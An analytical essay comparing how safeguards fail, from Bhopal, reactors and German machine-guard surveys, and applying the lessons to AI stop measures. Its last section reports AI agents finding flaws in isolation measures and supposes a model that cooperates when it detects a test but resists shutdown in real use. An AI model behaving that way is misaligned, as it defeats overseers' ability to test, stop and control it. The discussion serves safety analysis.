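The table below sets the earlier cases beside Bhopal, an Indian chemical disaster of 1984 at a plant that few people had feared.

| Case | Public fear | Safeguard | Link that failed or held | Daily cost of keeping it in service | Tested? | Could outsiders check? | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles until 1977 | Strong, mainly of Soviet attack | Launch code | Third failed: bypassed | Possible delay to a launch | No known test | No | Military rivalry |
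| Nuclear weapons in Europe | Strong, mainly of Soviet attack | Coded locks | Second held slowly, third probably held | Possible delay in firing | Not public | No | Military rivalry |
| Salem reactor, 1983 | Strong | Automatic shutdown | Third failed: neglected | Small | Every two months | Yes | Weak |
| American reactors since 1984 | Strong | Shutdown systems | Held | Small | Regularly | Yes | Weak |
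| Fukushima Unit 1 | Strong | Isolation condenser | Fourth failed: no practice | Small | Crew had never used it | Partly | Weak |
| Deepwater Horizon | Moderate, of spills | Automatic well sealing | Third failed: hidden faults | Small | Only in parts | Partly | Moderate |
| Therac-25 | Little | Software checks and pauses | Second and fourth failed | Interrupted treatments | Poorly | Partly | Unknown |
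| Year 2000 problem | Moderate and brief | Repairs to software | Held | None after the repair | Thoroughly | Partly | Weak |
| Uber, 2018 | Strong | Factory braking, human operator | Third and fourth failed | False alarms, wages | Operators rarely checked | Hardly | Strong |
| Waymo | Strong | Driving software, state permits | Mostly held | Slower or cancelled rides | Extensively | Partly | Strong |
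| OpenAI, July 2026 | Strong | Isolation, monitors, staff | Third and fourth failed | Delayed research | Isolation only | No | Strong |
| AI companies' promises to stop | Strong | Stop commitments | Third weakened | Lost ground to rivals | Only by short delays | Hardly | Strong |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Little | Cooling and gas treatment | Third failed: switched off or broken | Small | Unknown | Yes, but officials did not act | Moderate |

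In three pairs of cases, the level of public fear was about the same but the results differed: Minuteman missiles and weapons in Europe, Salem and later American reactors, and Uber and Waymo. The level of fear cannot explain the difference within any pair.

How much a safeguard burdens daily operations seems to affect how it fails. People deliberately bypassed or switched off the Minuteman code and Volvo's braking because they got in the way of work. Salem's breakers and the Deepwater Horizon's automatic system didn't interfere with anyone's work, and their faults went unnoticed. Bhopal fits this pattern less well, because its managers switched off equipment that cost little to run.

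Competitive pressure was strong in the Uber and OpenAI cases, but the safeguards at Salem and Fukushima failed without much of it. Testing helped only when it covered everything a safeguard had to do. Staff at Salem and on the Deepwater Horizon ran regular tests, yet the safeguards in both places had serious faults.

### Guards on factory machines

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, but the evidence from factory machines does not start from disasters. A guard on a press or lathe keeps hands away from moving parts, and an interlock often stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers sometimes disable the interlock by wedging or removing its switch.

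The HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers that later became part of the DGUV, published a study of how often people bypass protective devices on machines (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006). The researchers collected 940 questionnaires from people who worked in or inspected metalworking companies. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were managers and other staff on training courses.

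On average, these people estimated that nearly 37% of guards were bypassed, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*). So between 63% and 86% of guards were in service at any given moment, depending on how long the temporary bypasses lasted. Even the higher figure is below the 90% used earlier to illustrate each of the four links.

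The 37% figure is an average of informed guesses, not a count of guards. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower estimate, just under a third. The insurers' DGUV press release wrongly reported the 37% as a share of machines instead of guards.

When the researchers asked why people bypass guards, about 43% of the answers concerned time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. Convenience was also a common answer. Inspectors then examined 202 bypassed machines in detail:

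- The bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the cases needed no special tool or key.
- Most of the machines were fairly new, and about half carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules.
- Where workers had bypassed a guard for automatic operation or for setting up the machine, 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that job with the guard in service.
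- Companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown people how to do it.

Fear did not keep the guards on, even though the operators were risking their own hands. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added danger without the guards at 2.53 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.23. The researchers thought that long experience without an accident had led operators to believe that nothing would happen. If so, a safeguard that is rarely needed can weaken the fear that keeps people using it, even among those it protects.

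A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that companies bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the later survey covered all industries and asked about machines instead of guards. In wood and metal companies, the estimate was 39.6%. Still, 57% of respondents thought the practice had become less common over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

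Respondents whose managers tolerated bypassing estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by bypassing (36.8% against 17.9%). Managers' tolerance may encourage bypassing, but they may also tolerate it because their machines are hard to use with the guards on. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and its respondents were volunteers whom the insurers recruited partly through trade fairs and social media.

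British research supports the second explanation. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013) reports that a two-year study for the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, identified poor machine design as a particular influence.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticide in Bhopal, a city of about a million people. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid, and reacted with it. More than 40 tons of gas escaped. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) estimates 3,800 immediate deaths and cites other estimates as high as 10,000 for the first few days.

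The plant had several safeguards against such a leak, and most were out of service:

- Refrigeration should have kept the liquid near 0°C. Union Carbide's own investigation, quoted in the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *UCC’s Report*, found that it had been off since June and that the tank was at 15 to 20°C. Staff had drained the coolant for use elsewhere in the plant.
- An alarm should have warned of a high temperature. Staff had disconnected it when they stopped the refrigeration, according to IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database*.
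- A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas. Broughton reports that staff had turned it off three weeks earlier, while Union Carbide gave 23 October, almost six weeks before the leak, as the date it went on standby.
- A flare tower should have burned off any remaining gas. It had been out of action for three months, and corroded pipework was the reason, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

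It is hard to know how much gas these systems would have stopped. Union Carbide's investigators thought colder liquid would have reacted more slowly and given staff much more time.

Money explains much of the neglect. The plant was running at a quarter of its capacity because farmers could not afford pesticide, and in July 1984 its managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale. ICMR's teaching case *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* reports that the manager considered the safety systems unnecessary in an inactive factory, although the tanks were still full. Turning off the refrigeration saved perhaps a few hundred rupees of electricity a day. But this happened in June, before the order to close, so the planned closure explains the neglect of the scrubber better than it explains the loss of refrigeration.

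Earlier cost-cutting had also made the plant more dangerous. Bloch and Vaughen (2024) describe one example in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*. The builders saved money by making the tank's vent pipes from carbon steel, which rusts. A steady flow of nitrogen was supposed to keep the pipes dry, but when the pumps proved unreliable, staff used nitrogen pressure to move the liquid instead, which interrupted the flow. The pipes rusted and clogged, and staff flushed them with water, even though water was the substance they most needed to keep out of the tank.

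Bloch and Vaughen think flushing a leaking valve probably caused the disaster. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, though Broughton notes that many independent sources disputed this. The safeguards were meant to handle water in the tank however it got in.

### Whether fear improved upkeep

Few people in Bhopal feared the plant, but those living beside it had some warning. In October 1982 a leak injured four workers and drove nearby residents from their homes, according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 05*. NDTV reported that a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, spent three years warning officials about the plant, and that the state's chief minister assured the assembly that nothing was wrong. Broughton writes that local officials knew of safety problems but did not want to burden a large employer that was already struggling.

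The public feared nuclear reactors far more than chemical plants, yet Salem's owner still neglected the reactor's shutdown breakers. The cases differ more clearly in what happened afterwards. Salem's reactor stayed shut until its owner had replaced the faulty parts, whereas Bhopal's refrigeration stayed off for months and nobody forced the plant to repair it or empty the tanks.

This suggests that public fear does more to get known faults repaired than to prevent faults. But this is only one comparison, and the United States was much richer than India and had stronger regulators.

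Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, is a useful check because it handled the same chemical as the company's Bhopal plant. Its safety standards were far higher than Bhopal's before the disaster, when the public had little fear of either plant. After Bhopal, the company stopped production at Institute for a time. Shortly after the plant restarted in 1985, a toxic leak there put about 100 people in hospital, despite intense public attention.

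### Accidents as an alternative explanation

Perhaps safeguards come from accidents rather than fear. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events," sudden disasters that draw public and political attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), he found that the Exxon Valdez spill ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Three Mile Island had less concrete results because politicians were already deeply divided over nuclear power. But most of the reactor reforms came from regulators and the industry, so a study of Congress alone would miss them.

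Bhopal fits Birkland's theory well. The National Research Council credits the disaster with helping to produce a 1986 American law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about local chemicals. In 1990 Congress passed a law ordering new rules for chemical plants, including inspection and testing of critical equipment, which directly addresses the third link. The 1990 law also created the Chemical Safety Board, which later found the wiring faults in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer. India passed its Environment Protection Act in 1986 and amended its factory law the next year, according to *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*.

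Accidents therefore explain the timing of many safeguards better than the general level of fear does. But the locks on weapons in Europe and the Y2K repairs came before any disaster, so safeguards don't always require an accident. An accident also doesn't always produce adequate safeguards. In 1979 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and leaked for nearly ten months after its blowout preventer failed, yet in 2010 American rules still did not require anyone to test the Deepwater Horizon's automatic system.

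In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland is sceptical about what governments learn from disasters. He describes five common responses, only one of which combines a thorough investigation with changes based on its findings. The others include changing policy without an investigation and making no changes after a thorough one.

Accidents also work partly by frightening people, so the two explanations overlap. Three Mile Island released very little radiation but led to expensive reforms, while the rules for chemical plants changed only after thousands of people died at Bhopal. Governments may act after less harm when the public is already afraid. Two accidents are too few to establish this, but if it is true, fear would be useful even if accidents determine when reforms happen.

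### Plans that only reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke is more critical of what public worry produces. While researching the Exxon Valdez spill, Clarke found that the town of Valdez had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, which Clarke came to call "fantasy documents" because they promised things that nobody knew how to do.

*Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* gives the figures from one oil spill response plan. Of 4,000 barrels spilled, skimmers would collect 1,000 at sea and crews would recover 1,500 from the shore, for a total of 62.5%. Clarke would count 20% as a success, and writes that no response to an open-water spill had ever reached it. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water to a huge one.

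In 2010, Clarke suspected that the companies drilling in the Gulf had made the same mistake and never truly tested the blowout preventer at depth. Clarke was right about the automatic system, which mattered most.

If Clarke is right, more fear could produce more plans without better protection, since a plan reassures people whether or not it would work. This fits Salem, where the written quality programme was adequate but staff had not carried it out. It also fits AI companies' promises to stop that leave the conditions for stopping or restarting vague.

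But some plans do work. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's *Mission Improbable*, notes that the book describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. Guillén also criticises Clarke for not settling whether fantasy documents merely do no good or make people less careful. The decline in American reactor shutdowns is further evidence that planning and inspection can help. One way to tell a useful plan from a merely reassuring one is to check whether anyone has tried it under conditions like those of the emergency. Y2K contingency plans had often been tested this way, but OpenAI's August accounts of its new stopping procedures mention no drill.

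### Successes and failures that nobody notices

Safeguards that worked are easy to overlook. The table gives one row to Salem's two failures and one row to the NRC's record of no complete failure between 1984 and 2003, though that record must cover well over a thousand successful automatic shutdowns. At the later rate of 0.5 automatic shutdowns per reactor-year, roughly 100 American reactors have about 50 a year, and earlier rates were higher.

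Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose 1,000 factories each have a safeguard that is out of service 30% of the time, and each factory needs it once in 50 years. About 20 factories will need their safeguard each year, and about 6 of them will have an accident because it is out of service. But 300 safeguards are out of service at any moment, so investigating a year's accidents will uncover only about 2% of them. Minuteman crews had open launch panels for years without any public accident, and nobody would have discovered the faults in the Deepwater Horizon's emergency system in April 2010 if the well had stayed under control.

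It is therefore unclear whether famous cases make safeguards look better or worse overall, and they cannot provide a failure rate. The machine-guard surveys are a better guide to how often safeguards are out of service, though they rely on estimates and cover machines the public hardly fears. For feared technologies, the reactor record is the best evidence here that a safeguard can work almost every time.

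### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies face many of the same difficulties. Stopping a model costs money, most alarms will be false, and outsiders can see little of what happens inside the company. As with machine guards, the people who decide whether to use the safeguard may have gone many days without an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert that turned out to matter.

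AI safeguards are easier to test repeatedly than those for oil wells or nuclear reactors. A company can cheaply run thousands of copies of a model and try to stop each one, but nobody can cause thousands of oil well blowouts to test a blowout preventer. If a safeguard works in all of *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. (If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.) After 3,000 successful trials, the limit is 0.1%. American reactors, at 50 automatic shutdowns a year, would take 60 years to provide as many trials.

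Those trials provide less evidence if they share a weakness. Identical copies of a model running on the same software may all fail in the same way, as Salem's two breakers did, and 3,000 trials under one set of conditions provide little evidence about another. AI models also change every few months, so a company cannot rely on the same test results for decades. OpenAI's earlier tests of its isolation measures did not reveal the flaws that its agents found in July 2026.

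More seriously, a model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model would resist being stopped in real use but cooperates whenever it detects a trial, and it detects 99% of them. Only 30 of the 3,000 trials are then informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. If it detects every trial, running more of them will not show whether it would resist in real use.

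This matters less for an override that does not need the model's cooperation, such as cutting power to a server. Engineers can test whether the server stops, but they would still need to know where else the model's agents were running.

Customers' dependence on AI is another difference. When a reactor shuts down, other power stations can usually make up the loss, but a widely used model may have no ready replacement, which adds to the temptation to delay shutting it down. On many German machines, workers had no safe way to do a necessary job with the guard in service, so they bypassed it. AI customers will be in a similar position unless they have a tested way to keep working without the model.
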